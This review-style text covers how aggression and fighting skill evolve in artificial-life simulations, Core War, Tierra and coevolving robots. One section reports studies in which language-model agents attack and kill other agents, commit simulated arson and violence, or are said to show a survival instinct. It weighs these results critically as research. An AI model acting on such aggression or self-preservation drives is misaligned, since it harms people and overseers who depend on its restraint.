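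The evolved rules for fighting, trading and mating therefore affected diversity, but Hraber and colleagues did not report whether agents became more or less aggressive. The closest evidence is the average length of the agents' conditions, which was 0.98 letters in these experiments, compared with one letter at the start. This gives no sign of a general shift towards attacking everyone, although the average also includes conditions for trading and mating.

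Researchers also studied how predation affects whole communities, using Gecko, a modified version of Echo. With mutation switched off, they simulated a food chain of plants, herbivores and carnivores. All three survived only if the animals could choose nutritious prey and carnivores had fewer chances to attack than herbivores did. According to Yaeger, Holland found that combat was essential for complex genomes to evolve in Echo.

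### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Agents move around a grid and collect sugar. They use up some of it every turn and die if they run out.

Agents can also belong to one of two tribes. Each agent carries a string of cultural tags, all zeros or ones. Kehoe (2015) explains in *The Specification of Sugarscape* that the number of tags is always odd, so that one kind must be in the majority. Agents with more zeros are Blue, and those with more ones are Red. Under the rules Bochman (2024) reproduces in *Sugar Scapes*, an agent picks one tag position at random for each neighbour and changes the neighbour's tag there to match its own. An agent with the tags 00011 is Blue, but changing one zero to a one makes it Red, so enemies can end up in the same tribe without fighting.

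When combat is switched on, an agent chooses its move in five steps:

1. It looks along the four main directions as far as it can see.
2. It rules out sites occupied by its own tribe or by richer members of the other tribe.
3. It values each remaining site at the sugar there plus, if an enemy occupies it, the enemy's own sugar up to a fixed cap.
4. It rules out sites where it would be vulnerable to retaliation.
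5. It moves to the most valuable site, or the nearest of these if there is a tie. It kills any occupant and collects the reward.

A site usually counts as vulnerable to retaliation if the attacker could see an enemy from there who would still be richer than the attacker after the kill. However, Kehoe notes that researchers disagree about exactly what Sugarscape's rules mean, which makes their results hard to compare or replicate.

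For example, suppose a Blue agent with 20 sugar can move to an empty site with 4 sugar. It also sees two Red agents near each other. One has 12 sugar and stands on a site with 1, while the other has 25. The Blue agent cannot attack the richer Red agent. Whether it attacks the poorer one depends on the cap:

| | Cap of 2 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward for attacking the poorer Red agent** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
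| **Blue agent's sugar afterwards** | 23 | 31 |
| **Vulnerable to the richer Red agent?** | Yes | No |
| **Blue agent's choice** | Move to the empty site | Attack |

A larger cap on the sugar a killer can take makes killing more profitable. It also leaves the killer richer than more of its enemies, so the killer can attack more agents and fewer can attack it. With no cap, a killer takes all its victim's sugar, so we expect an early lead to grow. Even a cap of zero would not end the killing, because an agent would still attack a poorer enemy who occupied the site with the most sugar.

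In Sugarscape, every agent follows the same rule for attacking poorer enemies. Agents may differ in how far they see or how much sugar they need, but not in their willingness to fight, so selection cannot make the population more or less aggressive. Researchers can therefore use the model to study the effects of this rule, but not whether it would evolve.

### Language models in a Sugarscape-style world

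In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) replaced the fixed rules with language models. Agents lived on a 30 × 30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and finding a food source gave 50. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these options but gave the agents no goal, including survival.

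These agents did not evolve in the simulation. They could reproduce in some experiments, but the same unchanged language model controlled parents and offspring, so selection could not spread a tendency to attack. Any aggression came from the model's earlier training and its instructions.

In runs with up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others. Masumori and Ikegami then tested eight models under extreme scarcity. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, in a world without food. An agent that stood still would live for about 20 steps. If it killed the other immediately, it could live for about 20 more, but it would still die.

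Some trials added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials with attacks and with sharing:

| Model | Attacks | Attacks when called a game | Sharing | Sharing when called a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
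| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary instructions and in one of six when told it was in a game. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. The 0% results are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in 30% of trials would make no attacks in a set of six about 12% of the time.

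Masumori and Ikegami concluded that some models have genuine survival instincts, probably learned from human writing. They suggested that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because it no longer took the threat seriously. But if one sentence can have such a large effect, the model may just be continuing the kind of story the instructions suggest. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also unclear, because the study's text and table report opposite effects for the game sentence.

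They also reported that larger models were more aggressive. GPT-4o was more aggressive than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

### Do newer experiments agree?

Later studies used different rules, so they are not exact replications, and their results vary widely. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) put agents controlled by GPT-4o mini in a modified Sugarscape and ran each setting ten times. Attacks made up less than 5% of decisions overall, falling from about 4–5% when sugar was scarcest to 2–3% when it was most plentiful. Scarcity had a much smaller effect than the two-agent trials might suggest.

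Each agent also had an inherited number between −1 and 1. According to their instructions, a bigger difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other, but this difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether agents attacked. Agents attacked slightly more often when fighting offered more sugar on average than foraging (1.41% of encounters, compared with 1.03% of the others), although they could not see how much sugar their neighbours had.

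Claude models never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials, but another Claude model attacked often in a different world. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 agents controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid and varied how much food they needed each turn. When they needed 2 units, two runs produced 76 and 85 attacks. When they needed 7, one run produced 19, but most agents in that run died early and it lasted 20 turns instead of 60. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%.

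In another run, agents competed for mates and none attacked. Pasichnyk concluded that competition for mates eliminates aggression. But the run also had a smaller grid and let agents send messages, and Pasichnyk did not repeat it, so the cause is uncertain.

The instructions can also lead to aggression without requiring it. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), researchers instructed some agents to care only about their own survival and reproduction. One of them reasoned that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. The victim never fought back. A coalition of agents with moral instructions later killed the attacker, which by then had no allies.

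The largest differences between models come from *Emergence World* (2026), which ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each had ten agents and the same laws against theft, deception and destroying property. One model controlled all the agents in four of the towns, and the fifth had a mixture. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives the number of crimes in the four single-model towns:

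| Model | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 10 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | 10 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | 0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 0 |

Most of the crimes in the Grok town were arson or violence between agents, and everyone there was dead within four days. But every agent survived in the town with the most crime, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died within about a week because they neglected their own survival. Each town ran only once, so a second run with the same model might have turned out differently.

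## What evolves when programs survive by destroying other programs?

In Core War, a game that the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984, the only way to win is to destroy opponents, whereas killing in PolyWorld and Echo was just one way to get food. Players write small programs called warriors, which fight inside a simulated computer until one crashes or time runs out. Some researchers have let warriors evolve instead of writing them by hand.

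### How one program crashes another

Warriors share a memory that usually has 8,000 cells, arranged in a circle. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simple language made for the game. The simulator places the warriors at random and then runs one instruction from each in turn. The simulator treats code and data alike, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's.

A warrior crashes when it reaches a cell that the simulator cannot run, such as one containing only a number. Dwarf, one of Dewdney's first warriors, fills the memory with such cells. It has four instructions:

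| Address | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAT −1 | Stores a number, at first −1 |
| 2 | ADD #5 −1 | Adds 5 to the number stored one cell back |
| 3 | MOV #0 @−2 | Uses the number stored two cells back as a distance from that cell, and writes a zero there |
| 4 | JMP −2 | Goes back to address 2 |

Dwarf starts at address 2. Adding 5 to −1 gives 4, so the next instruction writes a zero four cells beyond address 1, at address 5. Dwarf then loops back, adds 5 again and writes a zero at address 10. After 1,600 zeros it has gone round the circular memory. It never hits itself, because its four cells lie between two of its targets, but it will hit any longer program that stays in one place. That program keeps running until it reaches the damaged cell.

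Players call this tactic bombing. A warrior can also copy itself to another part of memory and continue running there, so the bombs hit the old copy. The simplest self-copying warrior is Imp, a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell every turn. If Imp runs into Dwarf, it overwrites Dwarf's code, and Dwarf usually ends up running Imp's instruction, which makes the battle a draw between two Imps.

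The third classic tactic is scanning. A scanner checks cells for signs of an opponent and attacks where it finds them. It spends time searching but wastes fewer bombs on empty memory.

A warrior can also split into several processes that run different parts of its code. According to *CodeClash* (2025), which uses Core War to test language models, the warrior loses only when all its processes have died.

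### When programs cannot overwrite each other

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted programs to evolve without wrecking each other's code. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Each program has its own block of memory, containing code that other programs can read and run but not overwrite.

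Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Occasional copying errors supplied the mutations. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, starting mostly with old ones and those that made many errors.

No killers evolved, since the rules made killing by overwriting impossible. Parasites appeared instead, and a change to a single bit was enough to produce one:

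1. The original program finds its length by looking for markers at its beginning and end. It then copies that many instructions.
2. The mutation turned a marker in the middle into an end marker. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those.
3. The resulting offspring lacked the routine for copying. But when it searched for one, it could find a neighbour's routine and run that.

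Ray noted that parasites did not directly harm their hosts but did compete with them. A parasite has fewer instructions to copy than its host, and every new program in a full memory brings some other program closer to removal.

Some hosts then evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites evolved a way round it. "Hyper-parasites" did more damage to the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves then took over, until cheats 27 instructions long invaded them. The whole sequence took about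 a billion instructions of computing time.

Hyper-parasites were aggressive in the sense used here because they harmed their rivals, but they harmed only programs that tried to use their code. Protecting memory therefore changed the form of aggression without removing it. We cannot learn from Tierra whether selection would have favoured parasites over killers if both had been possible.

### The first evolved warriors

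Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, because a random change to Redcode nearly always breaks the program. Redcode instructions include numbers, so there are about 100 billion possible instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra.

*Core Wars Genetics* (1991) describes how John Perry evolved warriors from random code. A separate program bred the warriors, so they did not have to copy themselves. Each generation had 1,000 warriors of up to 64 instructions. They fought warriors that people had written for earlier tournaments, and scored three points for a win and one for a draw. The top 10% could then reproduce, and the higher scorers among them were more likely to. Their offspring mixed instructions from two parents, with occasional mutations.

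The table shows some generations from one run, including the number of wins against two of the human-written opponents, Quarter2 and Wang1:

| Generation | Battles won | Battles drawn | Wins against Quarter2 | Wins against Wang1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.2% | 4.7% | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 12.3% | 5.2% | 332 | 28 |
| **7** | 8.5% | 12.3% | 420 | 22 |
| **10** | 21.1% | 4.9% | 549 | 24 |

Perry concluded that predation can evolve within a few generations. But in the last two columns, wins against Quarter2 kept rising while wins against Wang1 had stopped rising by the fifth generation. Selection rewarded every win equally, so warriors could do well by improving against the easier opponents.

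Some warriors evolved to bomb the memory. Others repeated a single instruction, which made them hard to hit but harmless to their opponents. Still others started processes in arbitrary places that might contain the opponent's code. One type bombed the memory with Imps and then killed any that came back to it, but it died out within a few generations.

In another experiment, Perry removed the human-written opponents and let 900 warriors fight their neighbours on a grid. This setup is closer to the evolutionary games in earlier sections, where opponents evolve too. Attacking still evolved, but progress was less steady. Perry reported these results only from observation, since he had not finished analysing them.

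Two warriors from the first set of experiments entered the 1990 international tournament and finished 12th and 16th out of 26 finalists. Evolved warriors later beat the best human-written ones, but in a much smaller memory. *Evolving Assembly Programs*, by Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero, describes White Noise, which in August 2004 became the first machine-made champion of a league for tiny warriors. It stayed champion for nine months and defeated more than 70 human-written challengers, even though its code was public.

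Warriors in tiny leagues typically have at most 20 instructions and fight in 800 cells. The "nano" version allows only five instructions and 80 cells. In *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core*, Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero (2006) found that evolution reproduced the structure of the reigning champion and discovered a new strategy, in which the program modifies itself. Shorter programs leave far fewer possibilities to search. In Perry's encoding, each instruction has 40 bits, so a warrior of five instructions has 200 bits and one of 64 has 2,560.

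In *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model to climb the Core War hill* (2003), Corno, Sanchez and Squillero found that evolving warriors against each other was essential at the start but could be misleading towards the end.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026), researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI used a language model to make the mutations. They named their method after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with rivals that also evolve. The researchers expect AI systems to compete with each other increasingly and wanted to study such competition safely. Redcode programs run only on the simulated computer, so they cannot escape into a real one.

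The method works as follows:

1. It begins with one warrior, which a person or a language model has written.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short Redcode manual and the code of an existing warrior. It changes the code in ways that might improve it.
3. The simulator runs the changed warrior against all earlier champions at once. It repeats the battle 20 times from random positions and averages the scores.
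4. The changed warrior survives if it scores higher than the best warrior so far that behaves in a similar way, judged by how many processes it starts and how much of the memory it uses.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The round's champion then joins the list of opponents, and a new round begins. Earlier champions never change.

Step 4 prevents one successful type from displacing all the others. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior instead, evolution produced weaker champions. Larger language models did not significantly improve the results in early trials.

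### How the scoring rewards destruction

A battle lasts at most T = 80,000 time steps. If N warriors take part, those still running at each step share N/T points equally. Let Aᵢ be 1 while warrior i is running and 0 after it has crashed. Its fitness is then

fitness of i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N)

where the sum runs over all the time steps. With two warriors, there are 2 points in total, and the possible results include:

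| | Warrior 1 | Warrior 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both survive** | 1 | 1 |
| **Warrior 1 kills warrior 2 at half-time** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Both crash at half-time** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the warriors share the first point equally, and the survivor gets all of the second point. A warrior that kills its opponent earlier scores more, up to almost 2 points. As long as one warrior is still running, each gains exactly what the other loses, so a successful attack is selfish rather than spiteful. An attack can leave both warriors worse off only if both crash, and selection works against that.

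In larger battles, bystanders benefit from a kill as much as the attacker does. If one of ten warriors crashes at the start, the other nine get 1.11 points each instead of 1, whoever caused the crash. But a warrior that destroys all nine rivals at the start gets nearly 10.

Ordinary Core War competitions also reward destruction. According to *Hills*, a guide to the game's leagues, they score duels as Perry did, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Two warriors that always draw therefore average 1 point per duel, while two equally strong warriors that never draw average 1.5. When many warriors fight at once, corewar.info gives each survivor (W² − 1)/S points, where W is the number of warriors and S the number of survivors. If ten warriors fight and all survive, each gets 9.9 points, but a sole survivor gets 99.

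Some programs for evolving warriors tie reproduction to killing even more directly. *What is Core War?*, a news page for players, describes one that Terry Newton released in 2023, in which neighbours fight and a modified copy of the winner replaces the loser. This setup resembles Morgan and Steiglitz's version of the Hawk-Dove game, where hawks take over no matter how dangerous fighting is.

We should therefore expect attacking to evolve in Core War, and we can learn little from this about worlds where programs can prosper without attacking. The more interesting results are about which warriors succeed.

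### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 attempted changes per round. They compared the results with warriors that the language model wrote without any evolution:

| | Human-written warriors beaten | Beaten or drawn with |
|---|---|---|
| **One warrior without evolution, on average** | 1.7% | – |
| **Best of eight attempts without evolution** | 22.1% | – |
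| **All the evolved warriors together** | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| **One evolved warrior, on average** | – | 27.9% |

The combined figures for the evolved warriors count an opponent as beaten if any one of them beat it. For almost every opponent, evolution could therefore produce a warrior that beat it, but that warrior usually failed against others. A typical evolved warrior was still much better than one the model wrote on its first attempt, although the table exaggerates the difference because the 27.9% figure includes draws and the 1.7% figure does not.

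They then ran the method for many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. They tested each champion against 317 unfamiliar human-written warriors and measured the share that it beat or drew with. This share rose on average over the rounds, even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. One of the best evolved warriors, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 80% of the human-written warriors.

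Other warriors made with AI have since ranked among the best. In November 2026, the *CoreWar "Koenigstuhl" Page*, which ranks published warriors, listed Arvon by Stefan Kammann and Forge-AI first out of 1,115 on one of its main lists. *What is Core War?* describes Kammann's project as assisted by a language model. Other warriors won that month's tournaments for standard warriors. Because a language model can help design a warrior without any selection, Arvon's success is better evidence that AI can write strong warriors than that evolution can find them.

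### Similar behaviour from different code

The 96 runs began with different warriors, but their champions slowly became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against each human-written warrior, and these scores varied less from run to run as the rounds went on. The champions' code did not become more alike. The researchers compare this with birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

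The effect was weak and did not appear in every run. The trend suggests that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The same language model proposed the changes in every run, so the similarity may partly reflect the model's biases. But the code did not converge, and we might expect it to if those biases were the main cause.

Within each run, behaviour also changed less and less from one round to the next. This is partly a result of the method, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition in the following round. The second champion is one of two opponents, whereas the twentieth is one of twenty.

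Evolution also produced 77% fewer cycles when new warriors faced all earlier champions than when they faced only the latest one. In a cycle, one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

### What evolved besides attack

The most successful warriors started many processes and used little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win, so a warrior with hundreds of them can survive many hits. But the simulator runs only one instruction per warrior each turn, so a warrior with 100 processes runs each of them once every 100 turns. Warriors with few processes did best when they spread across the memory. These patterns are only approximate, because Kumar and colleagues averaged scores from battles against different opponents.

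Some warriors combined tactics. Ring Warrior Enhanced v9 both copied itself and bombed its opponents, which players had devised as separate strategies.

The scoring helps explain why durable warriors evolved. A warrior that lasts the whole battle gets at least 1 point even if it never harms anyone, and 1 point is the most that the average warrior can get. It also cannot lose a duel, and the test against unfamiliar opponents counts draws as successes. But durability alone does not explain the best results; Spiral Bomber beat 80% of the human-written warriors and drew with only about 4%.

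## Do coevolving predators, prey and fighters keep improving?

Robotics researchers in the 1990s had already run into cycles like those Kumar and colleagues found among Core War programs. They hoped to breed steadily more capable machines through coevolution, in which each side's fitness depends on opponents that are also evolving.

In 1979, the biologists Dawkins and Krebs suggested that predators and prey might drive each other to ever greater abilities in an arms race. They also listed less impressive outcomes: one side might drive the other extinct or reach its best possible design, both might get stuck, or the two might cycle endlessly through the same strategies.

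### Why a rising score may not mean improvement

Progress is easy to measure when the opponent stays the same. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), simulated prey evolved against predators with fixed hunting strategies. The prey's survival rate rose over the generations, up to a limit that depended on how the predators hunted. Since the predators never changed, the prey must have improved.

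When predators and prey both evolve, the prey's survival rate may rise because the prey have improved or because the predators have got worse. It may stay level because neither side is changing or because both are improving equally fast. A side can also improve while its score falls. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved robot predators that scored more the sooner they caught their prey. The predators' average score fell over 150,000 generations because the prey improved faster. But the last predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with about 0.25 against prey of their own time.

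Researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of progress:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement that also holds against earlier opponents, as in an arms race.
- Global progress is improvement against opponents in general, including unfamiliar ones.

In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a test for historical progress. It matches the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano used a fuller version, the master tournament, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), which adds opponents from later generations. Researchers can also test for global progress by using opponents that evolved in a separate run.

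### Improving in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how local progress can lead nowhere. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and half the population plays rock while the rest divide equally between paper and scissors. Paper then averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Paper spreads, which makes scissors more successful, and once scissors are common, rock spreads again. Under the replicator equation, the population returns exactly to where it started:

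| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| **A third of the way round** | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| **Two thirds of the way round** | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| **Full cycle** | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The average payoff is always zero, just as it would be in an arms race between equally matched sides. Matches between populations from different times can distinguish the two cases. The population with the most paper beats the original one by an average of 0.06 points per game, and the one with the most scissors beats the one with the most paper by the same amount. But the population with the most scissors loses to the original by 0.06, so no population is better overall, even though each does better than the one just before it.

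### Creatures that fought over a cube

In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, in a world with gravity and friction. Genes determined both the creature's body and the network that moved its joints. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature scored

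1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

and the second scored 2 minus this amount. A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube, with its opponent 3 units away, scored 1.5. If it pushed the opponent back to 7 units, it scored 1.75 without getting any closer itself.

In most runs, two populations evolved against each other. Each creature faced the best member of the other population from the previous generation. The creatures evolved to crawl, roll or topple towards the cube. Some then shoved the opponent away or pinned it down, while others covered the cube or carried it off.

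In some of Sims's runs, the lead switched many times as each side evolved a counter to the other's latest strategy, while in others one side stayed ahead throughout. Sims judged the results largely by eye, so we cannot tell from the changes of lead whether later creatures were better than earlier ones.

Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, repeated the contest with similar creatures and measured their progress. A full master tournament over 500 generations would have taken 250,000 contests, so they sampled every tenth generation, which reduced the number to 2,500. In one run, the two populations repeatedly overtook each other, but after about generation 120 one of them changed only through small adjustments to a single type of creature.

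Creatures in that run also lost abilities their ancestors had. A champion from about generation 310 could beat certain opponents that evolved a hundred generations later. None of the champions after it could beat those opponents until one from about generation 460.

### Robots that rediscovered the same tricks

Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada report in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* that a variety of efficient ways to chase and escape evolved within a few generations. Nolfi and Floreano's experiments show why such skills may not last.

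A simulated predator robot with a camera chased a simulated prey robot that was twice as fast but could sense only nearby objects. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds. Each side had a population of 100, and every robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The 20 best robots in each population left five mutated copies each.

Over ten runs of 100 generations, performance in the master tournament did not rise on average. Both sides kept switching between two types of strategy:

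| | Prey hides near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| **Predator waits and ambushes** | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

When predators chase, prey do better to keep moving. Predators then do better to wait for prey to come close. This makes hiding the best strategy for prey, but hiding prey are easy targets for predators that chase. In the best run, fast-moving prey took over at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back at generations 58 and 98.

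Cycling of this kind makes some recent claims hard to assess. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), simulated attackers and defenders adapted to each other, and the defenders' survival time repeatedly rose and fell. The paper calls this pattern a hallmark of an arms race, but cycling would produce it too. The paper also argues that the continuing cycle of strategies prevents agents from losing old skills, because opponents would exploit any gap. Nolfi and Floreano's robots, however, did lose old skills and had to rediscover them.

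The same study found that when one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies. This shows that an evolving opponent keeps up the pressure to change, but the changes need not be improvements.

### Keeping past champions as opponents

One remedy is to save the best individuals from every generation and keep using them as opponents. Suppose that hiding always beats ambushers and always loses to chasers, while constant movement does the opposite. If a prey robot faces ten ambushers, it wins every contest by hiding and none by moving, so hiding takes over. If five of the ten opponents are instead chasers saved from earlier generations, either strategy wins five. Selection then no longer favours a switch to hiding, and a robot that hides from ambushers but keeps moving against chasers wins all ten.

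In a later experiment, Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. Performance in the master tournament now rose steadily, and the robots refined their strategies instead of replacing them. However, when these robots competed against those from the first experiment, their advantage was smaller than expected from the tournament results.

Testing robots against past champions can also hold evolution back. As in the Core War experiments, recent champions make up a shrinking share of the opponents, so a robot gains less by countering a new strategy. Simione and Nolfi add that the saved opponents may resemble each other, so that robots learn to beat that one type and do badly against others. In a later experiment by Nolfi and Floreano, where the prey also had a camera, robots evolved without the archive tended to beat those evolved with it.

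### Richer senses, surroundings and brains

The prey's camera made a large difference. In the first experiment, the prey had blind spots behind them on both sides, which limited how well any one strategy could work. Once predators had adapted to a strategy, the prey could escape only by switching to another. With a camera that covered 240 degrees, the prey could keep refining the same strategy, and both sides improved for many generations without an archive.

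Senses can also evolve. In Cliff and Miller's simulations, pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front and evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. According to Nolfi and Floreano, however, both were specialised against their current opponents, and the published data do not show whether they cycled.

More varied surroundings helped a little. Nolfi and Floreano tested robots in five arenas with different shapes and obstacles. Robots need to avoid obstacles whatever their opponents do, so a mutant that loses this ability when it drops its old strategy is less likely to succeed. Progress lasted longer in some runs, but on average it stopped after about 20 generations.

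In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) evolved neural networks to control two simulated robots competing in a room with food. The robots used energy by moving and gained it by eating, and if they collided, the one with more energy won. Each robot's network started with no neurons between its sensors and its motors, and mutations could add neurons and connections. A robot could therefore gain a new skill without losing the circuits behind its old ones.

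A larger network usually performs worse until evolution has adjusted its new connections. Stanley and Miikkulainen protected these networks by grouping similar ones into species and making robots compete to reproduce mainly within their own species. The species also provided varied opponents. Each robot faced the champions of the other side's four best species and eight champions from earlier generations.

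To track progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen called a champion dominant only if it won most of 288 games against each earlier dominant champion. In 13 runs of 500 generations, an average of 15 dominant champions appeared. The average number of added neurons in the latest dominant champion rose from zero to almost six. When winners were chosen at random instead, very simple networks survived alongside complex ones, so growth was not inevitable.

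They also compared the final champions with the dominant champions from other runs, in order of appearance. A robot that could beat opponents up to the 13th of 15 scored 13/15, or 87%. The growing networks averaged 91%, while large networks of fixed size averaged 40%. Because the opponents came from separate runs, this is better evidence of global progress than a test within a single run. But all the opponents had growing networks, which may have put the fixed-size networks at a disadvantage. Miconi and Channon also point out that a dominant champion may lose to earlier individuals that were never dominant.

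Variety alone may not be enough to produce good players. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models wrote programs for a game of tag between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn at will. Two of the four methods tested had trouble producing good evaders. One looked for new strategies regardless of how well they worked, and the other proposed strategies without using the results of earlier games.

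### Testing against opponents held in reserve

Simione and Nolfi tried to remove strategies that improve against some opponents by getting worse against others. Their method takes turns between 80 predators and 80 prey. When it is the predators' turn, it works like this:

1. Select ten strong prey that differ in which predators do well against them, and the predator that does best against each.
2. For 100 generations, make a mutated copy of each of the ten predators, and replace the original if the copy does at least as well against the ten selected prey.
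3. Test the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, including the 70 held in reserve.
4. Keep the best 80 of these 90 predators.

The last step is likely to eliminate a predator that has improved only against the ten selected prey. Machine-learning researchers similarly test a model on data kept out of training, to check that it has not merely memorised its training examples.

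In five runs, both predators and prey made historical and global progress. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than those from generation 30,000 or earlier. Later generations showed no significant further gain, although five runs are too few to detect small gains. The robots' movements also became more complex, changing speed and direction more often.

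In a control version, every robot evolved against all 80 current opponents, with none held in reserve. These robots faced eight times as many opponents at once but made no detectable lasting progress.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared a revised version of this method with three that use archives. Each had ten runs with the same amount of simulated time. The table shows how the best robots from each method scored against the best opponents from all four. Predators scored more for catching prey sooner, and prey scored more for surviving longer:

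| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| **Archive of past champions** | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| **Archive that discards weaker champions** | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| **Archive shared by ten populations** | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| **Opponents in reserve** | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods produced global progress in the long run, so archives looked more effective than they had in Nolfi and Floreano's short experiments. But robots that evolved with archives sometimes got worse for a time, while those tested against reserved opponents improved in every phase.

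This study used a different kind of evolution from the earlier studies. Its algorithm tested 40 slightly altered copies of a robot's network, used their scores to estimate which changes would help, and adjusted the original accordingly. The results may therefore be as informative about gradient training as about selection.

### Is there a best strategy to find?

Even the best robots had weaknesses. One champion predator caught most prey but spun on the spot when a particular prey robot moved back and forth. That prey had found a movement that exploited this weakness, rather than becoming better at escaping in general.

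Nolfi and Floreano had found such weaknesses to be common. They took the best robots from several experiments, stopped them from evolving, and evolved new opponents against them from scratch. In most of the experiments, the new opponents soon evolved to beat the robots almost every time, even when the robots had become good against many different strategies.

The exception was an experiment with obstacles and light sensors. In eight out of ten attempts to evolve predators against the best prey, the most successful predators caught it less than 15% of the time. Early predators hardly ever caught the prey, so selection could not favor the better ones. Predators that evolved alongside the prey started with easier targets, and in nine out of ten runs the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

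Nolfi and Floreano concluded that cycling is not always a failure. If no single strategy works against everything an opponent might do, a population does best by switching quickly to whatever works now. They expected selection in such cases to favour robots that can adapt during their own lifetimes.

### Better fighters or more willing fighters?

These experiments tell us more about how fighting skill evolves than about whether animals or programs will choose to fight. In most of them, the designers had already decided that competitors must attack or escape:

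| | How to score | Score for avoiding the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator robot** | Touch the prey | Nothing |
| **Prey robot** | Avoid capture | Full score |
| **Duelling robot** | Collide while having more energy | Nothing |
| **Sims's creature** | Finish closer to the cube | Almost 2 points, if it keeps the cube |

A predator that left its prey alone would have no offspring, so selection could not favour peaceful predators. There was also no other food for them to evolve to eat.

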